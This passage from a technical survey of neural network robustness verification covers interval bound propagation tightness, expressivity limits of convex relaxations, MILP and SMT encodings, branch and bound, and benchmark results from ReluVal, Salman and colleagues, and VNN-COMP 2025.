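Tightness can fall this quickly even if the network does not amplify its input. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) notes that a product of random layers preserves the length of a typical vector on average if the layers are orthogonal, or if their weights are Gaussian with variance 1/n, where n is the layer width. Orthogonal layers preserve the length of every vector exactly. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that IBP bounds still grow exponentially with the number of random orthogonal layers. Each layer of 500 neurons multiplies the expected IBP radius by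 about 18. The optimal box, however, has the same expected radius after ten layers as after one, because the product of the layers is itself a random orthogonal matrix.

These formulas compare averages over many random networks, and a single network can differ from those averages. In *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, Hanin and Nica (2018) study the length of a fixed vector after many random layers, which determines the true radius here. When depth and width grow together, the logarithm of this length approaches a Gaussian distribution. The length itself then has a skewed distribution, and a few networks with unusually large values can raise the average well above the typical value. This effect is small for networks much wider than they are deep.

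### The correction for ReLU

A ReLU layer changes the result because some of its neurons output zero. In a random two-layer network, each hidden neuron is active with probability 1/2 for a given input. If the input box is small enough that no neuron is unstable, the network behaves like a linear one with about n/2 hidden neurons. The expected IBP radius is half that of a linear network with n hidden neurons, but the expected true radius is smaller only by a factor of about √2. Expected tightness is therefore about √2 · τ(n), or 0.079 at a width of 500.

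The factor approaches √2 as layers get wider. The exact formula from Mao and colleagues gives a factor of 1 for a single hidden neuron and 1.14 for two. In simulations on handwritten digits, they estimated it at 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with a theoretical value of 1.414. The convolutional network does not fully satisfy the theory's assumptions, because it uses the same weights at many positions.

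They also measured the tightness of larger untrained networks, based on a seven-layer convolutional classifier for color photographs. In both the linear and the ReLU versions, tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as predicted, although ReLU changes the constants.

### Bottlenecks

A layer narrower than the data causes a loss that the width law does not describe and that affects even the optimal box, so narrower layers are not necessarily better for IBP. Image data often has far fewer effective dimensions than pixels, so a network can compress and restore it with little or no error. Mao and colleagues examine whether a network can do the same with boxes.

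They consider data with d coordinates that lies in a k-dimensional subspace with a random orientation. The first layer maps each point to k numbers, and the second maps these back to d coordinates. Every point in the subspace returns unchanged. A box around the point has width in all d directions, however, including those outside the subspace, and each output coordinate mixes contributions from many inputs. For large d, the radius grows by these average factors:

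- IBP box: about 2k/π, or 0.64k
- optimal box: about √(2k/π) when k is also large, though still much smaller than d

With k = 100, the IBP radius grows by a factor of about 64 and the optimal radius by a factor of about 8. IBP's growth is therefore about 8 times the minimum possible for any box. In tests on synthetic data, Mao and colleagues confirmed that the radius grew linearly in k for IBP and more slowly for the optimal box.

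If k equals d, the network can avoid any loss by using the identity matrix for both layers, but sufficient width does not guarantee that it will. Suppose the first layer instead rotates a 784-pixel image at random and the second layer rotates it back. The output always equals the input, so the optimal box keeps its radius. The exact formula for IBP, however, gives an average growth factor of 1 + 2 · 783/π, or about 500, because the rotation mixes the pixels and IBP treats the mixed values as independent.

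### Limits of the linear and random-weight models

The radius formulas and sign conditions hold for linear networks with any weights. The width and depth laws also require random weights that are independent between layers. Training breaks this independence because it adjusts all the layers to reduce the same loss, and trained weights can make the path terms agree in sign more or less often than random ones. Therefore, 0.056 is a prediction for an untrained two-layer linear network and cannot be used to predict the tightness of a particular trained classifier.

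Training can also change how many neurons are active. If only 50 of 500 hidden neurons were active and the weights were otherwise still random, the argument behind the ReLU correction would give a tightness of τ(50), or about 0.18, which is three times the linear value.

A linear model also has no unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues handle ReLU networks by calculating tightness for an extremely small box around one input, where the network is linear, and they check this local value against an exact solver. The local value can be misleading for larger boxes, as in the earlier example ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. Around any nonzero x, a small enough box leaves one neuron active and the other at zero, so IBP is exact and local tightness is 1. But if x ranges over [−1, 1], both neurons are unstable and the IBP box is twice as wide as the optimal one, so the true tightness is 1/2.

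These laws apply to IBP but not to the tighter relaxations, which are exact on a linear network of any depth and lose precision only at unstable neurons. The linear theory cannot predict how much precision they lose there.

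## What these relaxations cannot prove for any network

How loose a bound is depends on how the network computes its function. In the aircraft example, IBP is loose on the original network but exact on one that computes x + 2y directly. Someone who can choose or train the network therefore cannot conclude from one loose bound that every network for the same task would have a loose bound. Some theorems show that networks with tight bounds always exist, and others show that certain losses of precision remain for every network.

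### Approximation theorems for IBP

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved the first general existence result in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019). For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any δ > 0, there is a single ReLU network whose IBP interval on every box of inputs extends beyond the range of f on that box by at most δ at either end. A box can be a single point, so the network's outputs are within δ of f.

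The proof divides the range of f into slices of height δ/2 and builds a subnetwork for each slice. The subnetwork outputs 0 where f is clearly below the slice and 1 where f is clearly above it, and its IBP interval is never wider than [0, 1]. The full network adds up the slices. On a given box, a slice contributes its full height if f is clearly above it everywhere, and nothing if f is clearly below it everywhere. If f takes values on both sides of a slice, the subnetwork's interval is [0, 1], which is correct. Only a few slices near the minimum and maximum of f on the box can be wrong, so the errors do not accumulate.

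*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020), by Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, gives a more efficient construction and extends the theorem to "squashable" activation functions, which a network can combine into a step-like function. Mirman and colleagues note that two hidden layers are enough for this version.

Neither theorem limits the size of the network. A function with values between 0 and 1 needs only 200 slices for δ = 0.01, but describing where in the input space f exceeds each level can take a very large network. A direct construction covers the input set with a grid of small cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten cells per side, a 784-pixel image needs 10⁷⁸⁴ cells.

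Converting an existing network is hard for another reason. Suppose a fast procedure could turn any ReLU network into one of moderate size with nearly the same outputs and nearly exact IBP bounds. Running IBP on the new network would then quickly answer robustness questions about the old one. These questions are NP-hard in general, so no such procedure exists unless P = NP.

### The floating-point version

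Both proofs assume exact real numbers, including some too large for a computer to represent. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for networks that run in floating-point arithmetic. This version is stronger in that the target function does not have to be continuous, and the endpoints of the IBP interval on every box within [−1, 1]ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs, are exactly the smallest and largest rounded values of the target on that box.

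The theorem covers almost all activation functions in practical use. It even covers networks with no activation function, which could compute only linear functions in real arithmetic. Rounding in floating-point arithmetic lets these networks compute nonlinear functions too. For example, in the common 64-bit format, adding 2⁵² to a smaller positive number and then subtracting 2⁵² rounds the number to the nearest whole number, so the two operations together compute a step function.

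So for every robust classifier on floating-point inputs, there is a network that gives exactly the same outputs and that IBP can certify as robust. The guarantee assumes a fixed order of addition. Like the earlier theorems, this one shows that a suitable network exists, but it does not show that training will find it.

### Three points on a line

Mirman and colleagues consider three data points, −2, 0 and 2, with the labels −, + and −. The network's prediction is the sign of its output. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around all three points to every radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that, in real arithmetic, IBP fails to verify robustness for at least one of these points and radii on any ReLU network, whatever its size or architecture.

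A small family of networks shows what goes wrong. For any K of at least 1, let

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 + K(x − 1)) − ReLU(1 − K(x + 1)).

This function is positive for x between −1 and 1 and negative beyond those points, so it has the required robustness. On the interval [−r, r], both ReLUs have the same maximum, but they reach it at opposite ends. IBP subtracts both maxima at once, so its lower bound is positive, which proves robustness around 0, only if r is less than 1 − 1/(2K). This limit is 0.5 for K = 1, 0.9 for K = 5 and 0.99 for K = 50, and it is below 1 for every K.

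The obstacle is that f is 0 at both x = 1 and x = −1. The two ReLUs output (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = −1. The smallest box containing both pairs has its centre at (1/2, 1/2), where the output is also 0 because f depends only on the sum of the two ReLUs. No input produces this pair, but the IBP box already contains it at r = 1 − 1/(2K), although the interval does not yet reach the points where f is 0.

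Mirman and colleagues generalize this to every ReLU network. They prove that if several inputs share an output value y, there is a box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs whose IBP interval contains y. The proof goes through the network's elementary operations one at a time. At an addition, all pairs with the same sum lie on a line, and so does the centre of the box around them. The proof then uses a lemma to get from this centre back to the input. For any box B strictly inside the box around a subnetwork's true outputs, the lemma gives a box strictly inside the original input box whose IBP result contains B.

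The output of any ReLU network that labels the three points correctly must cross zero somewhere between −2 and 0 and again between 0 and 2. The output is positive between the two crossings nearest to 0. By the theorem, however, some input interval strictly between these crossings has an IBP output interval that contains 0. If the input interval does not include the point 0, we can widen it until it does, and the IBP output interval will still contain 0. The network therefore has a robustness property around the middle point that IBP cannot prove.

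This is consistent with the approximation theorems. For a fixed radius such as 0.9, some target function stays at least 1/2 away from zero on all three intervals. A network with δ = 1/4 then has IBP bounds with the correct sign. As the radius approaches 1, the smallest output on the middle interval approaches 0 for any continuous classifier with the required robustness, so it eventually falls below any fixed error. The floating-point theorem avoids the problem because there are only finitely many inputs, and the target can jump from one sign to the other between neighbouring numbers.

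Mirman and colleagues present their results as explaining why certified networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. The three-point theorem alone is weak evidence for this, because it rules out only proofs at radii arbitrarily close to the limit, while standard benchmarks fix the radius. Hwang and colleagues cite the approximation theorems for the opposite view, that certifiable networks are not fundamentally less expressive, but those theorems provide little information about networks of practical size.

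These limits also depend on the activation function. According to Mirman and colleagues, their theorems extend to any bounded activation that never decreases, but not in the same form to activations such as the absolute value. A network that uses |x| as its activation can compute 1 − |x| with exact IBP bounds, but in preliminary experiments such activations made networks no easier to train or certify.

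### Networks with one hidden layer

For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a limit that also applies at fixed radii. The data points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly +1 or −1 at each. IBP must prove the correct sign within α of every point, where α is at most 1. No network with one hidden layer allows this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That threshold is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

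A zigzag line through nine such points has a slope of +1 or −1 everywhere, and its slope changes by 2 at each of its seven turns. Suppose each turn comes from a neuron that becomes active there and stays active for all larger x. At the last point, the absolute slopes of the active neurons then add up to 1 + 7 · 2 = 15. The slopes themselves cancel to a true slope of 1 or −1, but IBP adds their absolute values. At a radius of 0.5, this gives an interval of half-width 7.5 around an output of +1 or −1. If some neurons instead become inactive as x increases, part of the total moves to the first point. Mirman and colleagues show that the total still exceeds 2/α at one end or the other, which is enough for the IBP interval to contain zero.

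A network with one hidden layer can classify any finite set of points on a line robustly, for perturbations up to half the smallest distance between them, so the limit comes from IBP rather than from what the network can compute.

A second hidden layer removes it. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a step function that is 0 up to a point a, rises in a straight line to β at a point b, and then stays at β:

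β − ReLU(β − β · ReLU(x − a)/(b − a)).

The inner ReLU cuts off everything below 0 and the outer one cuts off everything above β, so IBP is exact on every interval. A network can classify the alternating points by starting at −1 and placing a step of height 2, alternately up and down, in each gap between the intervals of radius α. Every step is constant on each of these intervals, so IBP returns exactly +1 or −1. Nine points need eight steps, with eight neurons in each hidden layer. The same construction works for any number of points and any α below 1.

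### Functions that a relaxation can handle exactly

Baader and colleagues require a network to compute a given function exactly, not just with a small error, and they require the relaxation to give the exact output range on every input box. They consider continuous piecewise linear functions, the class that ReLU networks compute. Their results for functions of one variable follow.

| Relaxation | Every monotone function | Every convex function | Every function |
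|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

A monotone function never changes direction, so a network can build it from the steps above, and IBP is exact for that network. The absolute value, which takes the same values on both sides of 0, shows why IBP fails for convex functions. The theorem of Mirman and colleagues rules out exact IBP bounds for any network that computes it.

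Baader and colleagues consider two versions of DeepPoly, one that fixes the lower line of every unstable ReLU at slope 0 and one that fixes it at slope 1. With slope 0, the bound still depends on how the network computes the function. On [−1, 1], the formula −x + 2·ReLU(x) for |x| gives a lower bound of −1, because the lower line replaces the ReLU by 0 and leaves −x. The formula ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives the correct lower bound, 0. In general, a convex function has exactly one suitable network of this one-layer form, in which every ReLU increases away from the function's minimum.

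The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines, so it gives the exact range for both formulas for |x|. For a convex function with n bends, each ReLU can be active to the left or right of its bend, so there are 2ⁿ suitable networks. A multi-neuron relaxation that treats all ReLUs in a layer together can be exact for every function of one variable if the function is written as a suitable network with a single hidden layer.

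### Why the triangle fails on the maximum

Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computes max(x, y), a function of just two inputs, with exact bounds on every box, even using the triangle relaxation. This is so even though the function's largest value on a box is simply the larger of the two upper limits.

The proof zooms in on a small part of the diagonal x = y, where the function bends:

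1. A finite network has finitely many linear regions. Somewhere on the diagonal there is therefore a small square in which every ReLU either does not switch at all or switches exactly on the diagonal.
2. Inside this square, every ReLU that switches depends only on z = x − y. Any sum of such ReLUs can be replaced by a multiple of z plus a multiple of ReLU(z), without making the triangle bounds looser.
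3. The same replacement works for a ReLU applied to such a sum. Repeating it layer by layer reduces the whole network to a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y).
4. The only function of this form that equals max(x, y) is y + ReLU(x − y), whose triangle bound is too high, as the earlier example showed.

The original network's bounds are no tighter than the reduced network's, so they are not exact on this square either. Adding layers and neurons can shrink the square but cannot remove it. On a square with side length s, the upper bound is too high by s/2, so the error can be very small, and the result is compatible with the approximation theorems. Those theorems also hold for the triangle, because it is at least as tight as IBP.

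Every single-neuron relaxation has the same limit, because none is tighter than the triangle relaxation. Baader and colleagues classify constraints on a neuron's separate inputs, such as y + v ≤ 1 from the earlier example, as multi-neuron relaxations.

### Whole layers relaxed jointly

A multi-neuron relaxation can always be strengthened by including more neurons in its constraints, so one failure does not prove that a stronger version would also fail. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, therefore study the strongest possible version that works one layer at a time. For each layer, it uses the convex hull of all combinations of inputs and outputs, which is the smallest convex set containing them. They prove that even this relaxation is incomplete. The proofs have been formalized in Lean, a language for computer-checked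 mathematics.

One of their constructions has a single input x in [−1, 1]. The first hidden layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x), and the rest of the network computes

2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − 1/2|.

As x goes from −1 to 1, the pair (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then in another to (2, 1). The smallest output along this path is 1. The convex hull of the path also contains (1, 1/2), the midpoint between (0, 0) and (2, 1), where the output would be 0. No input produces this point, but the first layer's relaxation allows it. The constraints on later layers relate each layer only to the next, so they cannot exclude any point that the first layer's relaxation allows. The lower bound is therefore 0 instead of 1.

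Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes this error as large as desired, but this alone would mean little because the true output range also widens. Mao and colleagues use another construction to show that the relaxed range can also be any number of times wider than the true one.

A relaxation that covers several consecutive layers at once can exclude the point in this example. If it covers the whole network, its bounds are exact, but computing them means solving the original problem. For any fixed fraction below 100%, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which a relaxation covering that fraction of the layers at once fails. They separate the two halves of the network with layers that pass their values on unchanged, adding enough of them that no group of layers in the relaxation includes parts of both halves. If the halves have 4 layers in total and the relaxation covers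 90% of the network, 46 added layers are enough, because the full network then has 50 layers and each group covers only 45. Similar results hold for the sigmoid and tanh activations.

### Rewriting the network

Removing the inserted layers would defeat that construction, which shows how much can depend on rewriting a network without changing its function. Mao and colleagues prove that for any ReLU network and any one convex polytope of inputs, such as a box, a suitable rewriting makes the strongest layer-wise relaxation exact. Let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of an output y. The new network appends

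m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This leaves every value between m and n unchanged, so it does not change the network's real outputs. Call the two ReLU outputs p and q. For any y, however far from the real outputs, p − q lies between 0 and n − m. These inequalities are linear, so they also hold on the convex hull that the joint relaxation uses. The final bounds are therefore exactly m and n, however loose the earlier bounds were.

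The construction uses the exact bounds that a verifier is trying to find, so it offers no practical method. It also works for only one input set, whereas Baader and colleagues require exact bounds on every box. For one set, even IBP can be made exact in much the same way. Applying the two cuts in sequence, as in the step function, gives

n − ReLU((n − m) − ReLU(y − m)),

and the box rule returns exactly [m, n]. The theorem therefore does not by itself establish an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, although Mao and colleagues present it as one.

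The maximum of two numbers is better evidence that the joint relaxation has an advantage. The network y + ReLU(x − y) computes this maximum, and its output is linear in y and the ReLU's output. A linear function has the same maximum and minimum on a set as on its convex hull, so the joint relaxation is exact on every box. No single-neuron relaxation is exact on every box for any network that computes the maximum. Mao and colleagues also show that comparing inputs one after another gives exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1.

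### Splitting the input

A verifier can also make the relaxation exact without changing the network by dividing the input set. In the example with u₁ and u₂, splitting at x = 0 gives two pieces, and the first layer maps each to a line segment. Each segment is convex, so its hull adds no unreachable points, and the lower bound on each piece is the correct value, 1. Mao and colleagues prove that the strongest layer-wise relaxation is exact whenever each piece is a convex polytope and remains one through the network. Finitely many such pieces are always enough, because a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions.

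Single-neuron relaxations also become exact after enough splits, at the latest when no unstable neurons remain. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the joint relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation, and it can need far fewer. For the maximum of d numbers, they count 2ᵈ⁻¹ pieces for a single-neuron relaxation (512 for ten numbers) and one for the joint relaxation.

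This comparison assumes the worst order of splits and assumes that splitting continues until every neuron is stable. A verifier that splits on the last comparison first can handle ten numbers with ten pieces. If the last number is the largest, the output equals that number, and its range is known without further splits. Otherwise, the verifier continues with the remaining numbers. The exponential gap in this example therefore comes from the splitting rule as well as from the relaxation.

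## Comparison with exact verifiers

The theorems show that a relaxation can lose precision, sometimes on every possible network. Measuring the loss on a particular network requires the true minimum of the margin, or at least a verdict that doesn't depend on the relaxation. Exact verifiers can provide both. Most of them also use relaxations, but within a search that continues until it reaches a definite answer.

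### A ReLU with a binary variable

An unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output v is either active (v = z) or inactive (v = 0). A mixed-integer linear program records this choice in a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and it adds four inequalities:

- v ≥ 0
- v ≥ z
- v ≤ ua
- v ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes v ≤ z, so v = z, and z cannot be negative because v ≥ 0. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes v ≤ 0, so v = 0, and z cannot be positive because v ≥ z. These constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Together with the equation z = Wx + b for every layer, they describe the whole network, so the program's optimum is the true minimum of the margin.

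The bounds l and u usually come from a relaxation and have to be valid. Loose bounds don't change the final answer, but they slow the search because they make more neurons appear unstable, and each of these needs its own binary variable.

They also weaken the bounds that the solver computes along the way. The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Eliminating a from the last two inequalities gives v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle. The solver therefore starts from the triangle relaxation, which is looser for wider intervals.

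For example, the network y + ReLU(x − y) computes the maximum of two numbers x and y between 0 and 1. The linear program gives an upper bound of 1.5, at x = y = 1 and v = 0.5. The inequalities force a to be 0.5 at this point, so the solver tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately. The output is y when a = 0 and y + (x − y) = x when a = 1. Both are at most 1, so the true maximum is 1.

### Satisfiability solvers and NP-completeness

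A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver instead searches directly for a counterexample, which is a set of values that satisfy the network's equations, lie in the input ranges and violate the property. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the property is true. Reluplex, one such solver, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It temporarily ignores the condition v = max(0, z), repairs violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only if repairs keep failing.

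A network with 300 unstable neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 · 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive states. Solvers rule out most of these without examining them individually, but verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that quickly found one whenever one exists could also quickly solve every other problem in NP. This includes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C".

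VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, uses this connection to test its entrants. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, each turned into a network with one hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c clauses needs c + 2v hidden neurons.

A network of that size can encode the formula as follows. Each input lies in [0, 1], with 0 for false and 1 for true. The neuron ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C)) represents the clause "A or B or not C" and is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Two more neurons per variable compute |x − 1/2|, which is 1/2 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The second output uses these values to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. A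 counterexample then exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

Three tools solved all 100 of these problems, including any with the maximum size of 700 hidden neurons. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns a relaxation into an exact method by applying it to smaller and smaller parts of the problem:

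1. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin for one part. If the bound is above zero, the property holds there.
2. If not, the verifier runs the network on a few inputs from that part. If one of them violates the property, the search ends with a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, the verifier splits the part in two and repeats the procedure on each half.

The property is true once every part has a proof. MILP solvers work in much the same way, with binary variables to split on.

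In the aircraft example, a single split is enough to prove that the steering angle is at most 20. Wang and colleagues halve the range of y, which gives these intervals:

| Range of y | 2x + 3y | x + y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 5] | [11, 27] | [5, 11] | [0, 22] |
| [1, 3] | [11, 21] | [5, 9] | [2, 16] |
| [3, 5] | [17, 27] | [7, 11] | [6, 20] |

The two halves together give [2, 20]. The old upper bound of 22 required y = 5 for one neuron and y = 1 for the other, and neither half contains both values. In the upper half, the second neuron is at least 7, so the output is at most 27 − 7 = 20. The box rule still treats the neurons as independent, but the split has removed the most extreme of the impossible combinations.

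Halving the range of x instead gives an upper bound of 21, which is still too high. To choose which input to split, ReluVal, the verifier of Wang and colleagues, estimates each input's influence by multiplying the output's largest possible rate of change with respect to that input by the width of the input's range. This gives 1 · 2 = 2 for x and 2 · 4 = 8 for y, so ReluVal would split y. It also checks whether the output always rises or always falls with an input, in which case it only has to consider the two ends of that input's range. Here the output rises with both inputs, so its maximum is 16, at x = 6 and y = 5.

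More splits bring the bound as close to the true value as desired. Wang and colleagues prove that the excess width shrinks at least in proportion to 1/N when a verifier divides each input's range into N equal parts. In the aircraft example, dividing both ranges this way gives an upper bound of 16 + 6/N. However, dividing the ranges of d inputs this way creates Nᵈ boxes. Reaching 16.1 would take 60 parts per input, or 3,600 boxes. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in a digit image would create about 10²³⁶ boxes.

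For networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split a neuron into two cases, one where it is active and one where it is inactive. The neuron is linear in each case. A verifier needs at most as many levels of splits as there are unstable neurons.

Splitting a neuron helps only if the verifier keeps the resulting linear relation. Suppose it treats the ReLU in y + ReLU(x − y) as active but then uses the box rule. The ReLU's output and y both still lie in [0, 1], so the upper bound is still 2. If the verifier instead replaces the ReLU with the formula x − y, y cancels and the bound is 1. In the aircraft example, neither neuron is unstable, so there is no neuron to split, and only splitting the inputs can tighten the boxes.

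### What to compare a bound with

The most direct measure of looseness is the difference between a relaxed bound and the exact optimum. This difference depends on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 makes it 10 times as large without changing any classification, so a ratio such as tightness is easier to interpret. The exact optimum is available only if the solver finishes, which is more likely for small networks, small perturbations and networks that are easy to verify. An average over the finished cases leaves out the hard ones, where the relaxation may be much looser.

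Researchers can also measure the share of properties that a verifier proves within a time limit. This measure includes the hard cases, but it treats a lower bound of −0.001 and one of −100 as the same failure. The share also depends on the hardware, the time limit and the selection of problems. Some of the unproved properties are false, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean the verifier is weak.

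When exact answers are unavailable, a verifier's bound can be compared with the result of an attack. Suppose a verifier proves that an image is robust to changes of up to 0.02, and the smallest change an attack finds that causes a misclassification is 0.06. The true limit lies between these values. The factor of 3 between them could come from a loose bound, a weak attack, or both.

Attacks can miss many counterexamples. Wang and colleagues tested an attack by Carlini and Wagner on 40 problems that had counterexamples, all involving collision-avoidance networks. The attack found a counterexample in 24 of the problems when run from 50 random starting points per problem, and in only 6 when run from 10. ReluVal found a counterexample in all 40.

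### ReluVal and Reluplex in 2018

Wang and colleagues report that symbolic intervals reduced the error in the estimated output ranges by 85.67% compared with plain intervals. Symbolic intervals also cut the average depth of the tree of splits by up to 49% and the running time by 99.99%. A full binary tree with 20 levels of splits has about a million leaves, whereas one with 10 levels has 1,024, so a moderately tighter bound can eliminate almost all of the search.

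Splitting the most influential input first reduced the average depth by about 11% and the running time by up to 96%. Checking whether the output always rises or always falls hardly changed the depth, but it reduced the running time by about 17%.

ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex on 15 properties of collision-avoidance networks, but the speed-up varied widely. ReluVal proved one property in 0.1 seconds, compared with 43 minutes for Reluplex, but on another the two tools took about 33 and 34 hours. The median speed-up was 107 times. The ratio of total times was only about 8.5, because a few slow properties account for most of the total. This ratio understates ReluVal's advantage, since Reluplex timed out on four properties and its total includes only the time it ran before stopping. ReluVal's search is also easy to spread over several processor cores.

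Splitting the input range can show where a property fails, as well as whether it fails. In one test, only the distance to the intruder varied, between 400 and 10,000. ReluVal divided this range into 262,144 pieces and found that every counterexample had a distance above about 6,402.

These networks have five inputs. Wang and colleagues also tried ReluVal on a digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 neurons and an accuracy of 98.28%. ReluVal proved the classifier robust on 956 of 1,000 images when each pixel could change by one brightness level, and on 721 when each could change by two. The share fell quickly towards zero for larger changes, and more runs timed out.

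### Testing the best layer-wise relaxation

ReluVal's symbolic intervals lose all dependence on the inputs at an unstable neuron. Salman and colleagues tested how much a better relaxation could recover without splitting. They used the tightest relaxation that treats each activation separately. By their equivalence theorem, the corresponding dual methods cannot give tighter bounds. They solved linear programs for the intervals of all hidden neurons and then for the margins. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 years of processor time.

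The experiments compared this relaxation with one by Wong and Kolter that needs much less computation because it chooses the multipliers by a fixed rule instead of optimizing them. The networks included fully connected and convolutional classifiers for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10). Some were trained ordinarily, some were trained on images altered by an attack (adversarial training), and others were trained to minimize a loss computed from Wong and Kolter's relaxation.

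The first experiment measured robust error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies or that some permitted change could make it misclassify. Attacks give a lower limit on this share because each success is a counterexample. Verifiers give an upper limit by counting every image they cannot prove robust as an error. An MILP verifier searched for both proofs and counterexamples, with a time limit of one hour. The table shows results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

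| Training | ε | Attack | MILP, lower to upper limit | Best layer-wise relaxation | Cheap relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
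| With the relaxation | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the best relaxation reduces the upper limit by about 10 percentage points. It still leaves 61.59% of the images without a proof, compared with 34.37% for the MILP verifier. So the network is robust on at least 27% of the test images for which no verifier limited to layer-wise relaxations can prove it. This conclusion doesn't depend on the strength of the attack. For another 18% of the images, the MILP verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample within an hour, so the true share could be higher.

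The MILP verifier finished on every image only for the networks trained with the relaxation, so only these networks have an exact robust error. The relaxation is also tightest on them. At ε = 0.1, the bound from the best relaxation is less than 3 points above the exact error. Measuring looseness only on these networks would therefore make the relaxation look tighter than it is on others.

Salman and colleagues conclude that the best relaxation does not improve much on the faster one. The last row is an exception in relative terms, because the best relaxation removes almost all of the faster one's 7-point excess. But that network already misclassifies 39% of unaltered images, so the improvement has little practical value.

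In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues compared the largest perturbation that each method could certify with the smallest harmful perturbation that an attack found. They used only ten images from each dataset because the relaxation took so much computation. The attack's perturbation was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified one for digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, less than 1.5 times as large for digit classifiers trained with the relaxation, and 1.5 to 2 times as large for the photograph classifiers. The best relaxation again closed only a small part of the gap. These ratios are weaker evidence than the MILP results because the sample is very small and the attack could have missed smaller harmful perturbations, which would account for some of the gap.

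### VNN-COMP 2025

Most of the leading tools in the 2025 competition combined a relaxation with branch and bound, as Salman and colleagues had suggested. Eight teams entered, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The regular track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track had 9. Each tool ran on rented computers of equal cost, and the time limits for each benchmark totaled at most six hours. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

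The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds by back-substitution on graphics processors. It tightens them by iteratively adjusting the slopes in its linear relaxation. After splitting a neuron, it adds the new condition to the bound with a multiplier, as in Lagrangian relaxation. It also adds joint constraints on several neurons, and for smaller networks it uses an MILP solver with intervals from its own relaxation.

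NeuralSAT, in second place, combines relaxed bounds with a technique from satisfiability solving. When a combination of active and inactive neurons leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records that combination and avoids it in the rest of the search. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes and split both inputs and neurons. The table gives the results for the regular track.

| Tool | Benchmarks entered | Problems solved | Wrong answers, strict rule | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
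|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 16 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 15 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 14 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 9 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 15 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

Progress since 2018 is clearest on the collision-avoidance networks. Checks of the original ten properties had taken between seconds and days, and some had never finished. The competition used 186 problems based on those properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all of them, proving the property in 139 problems and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

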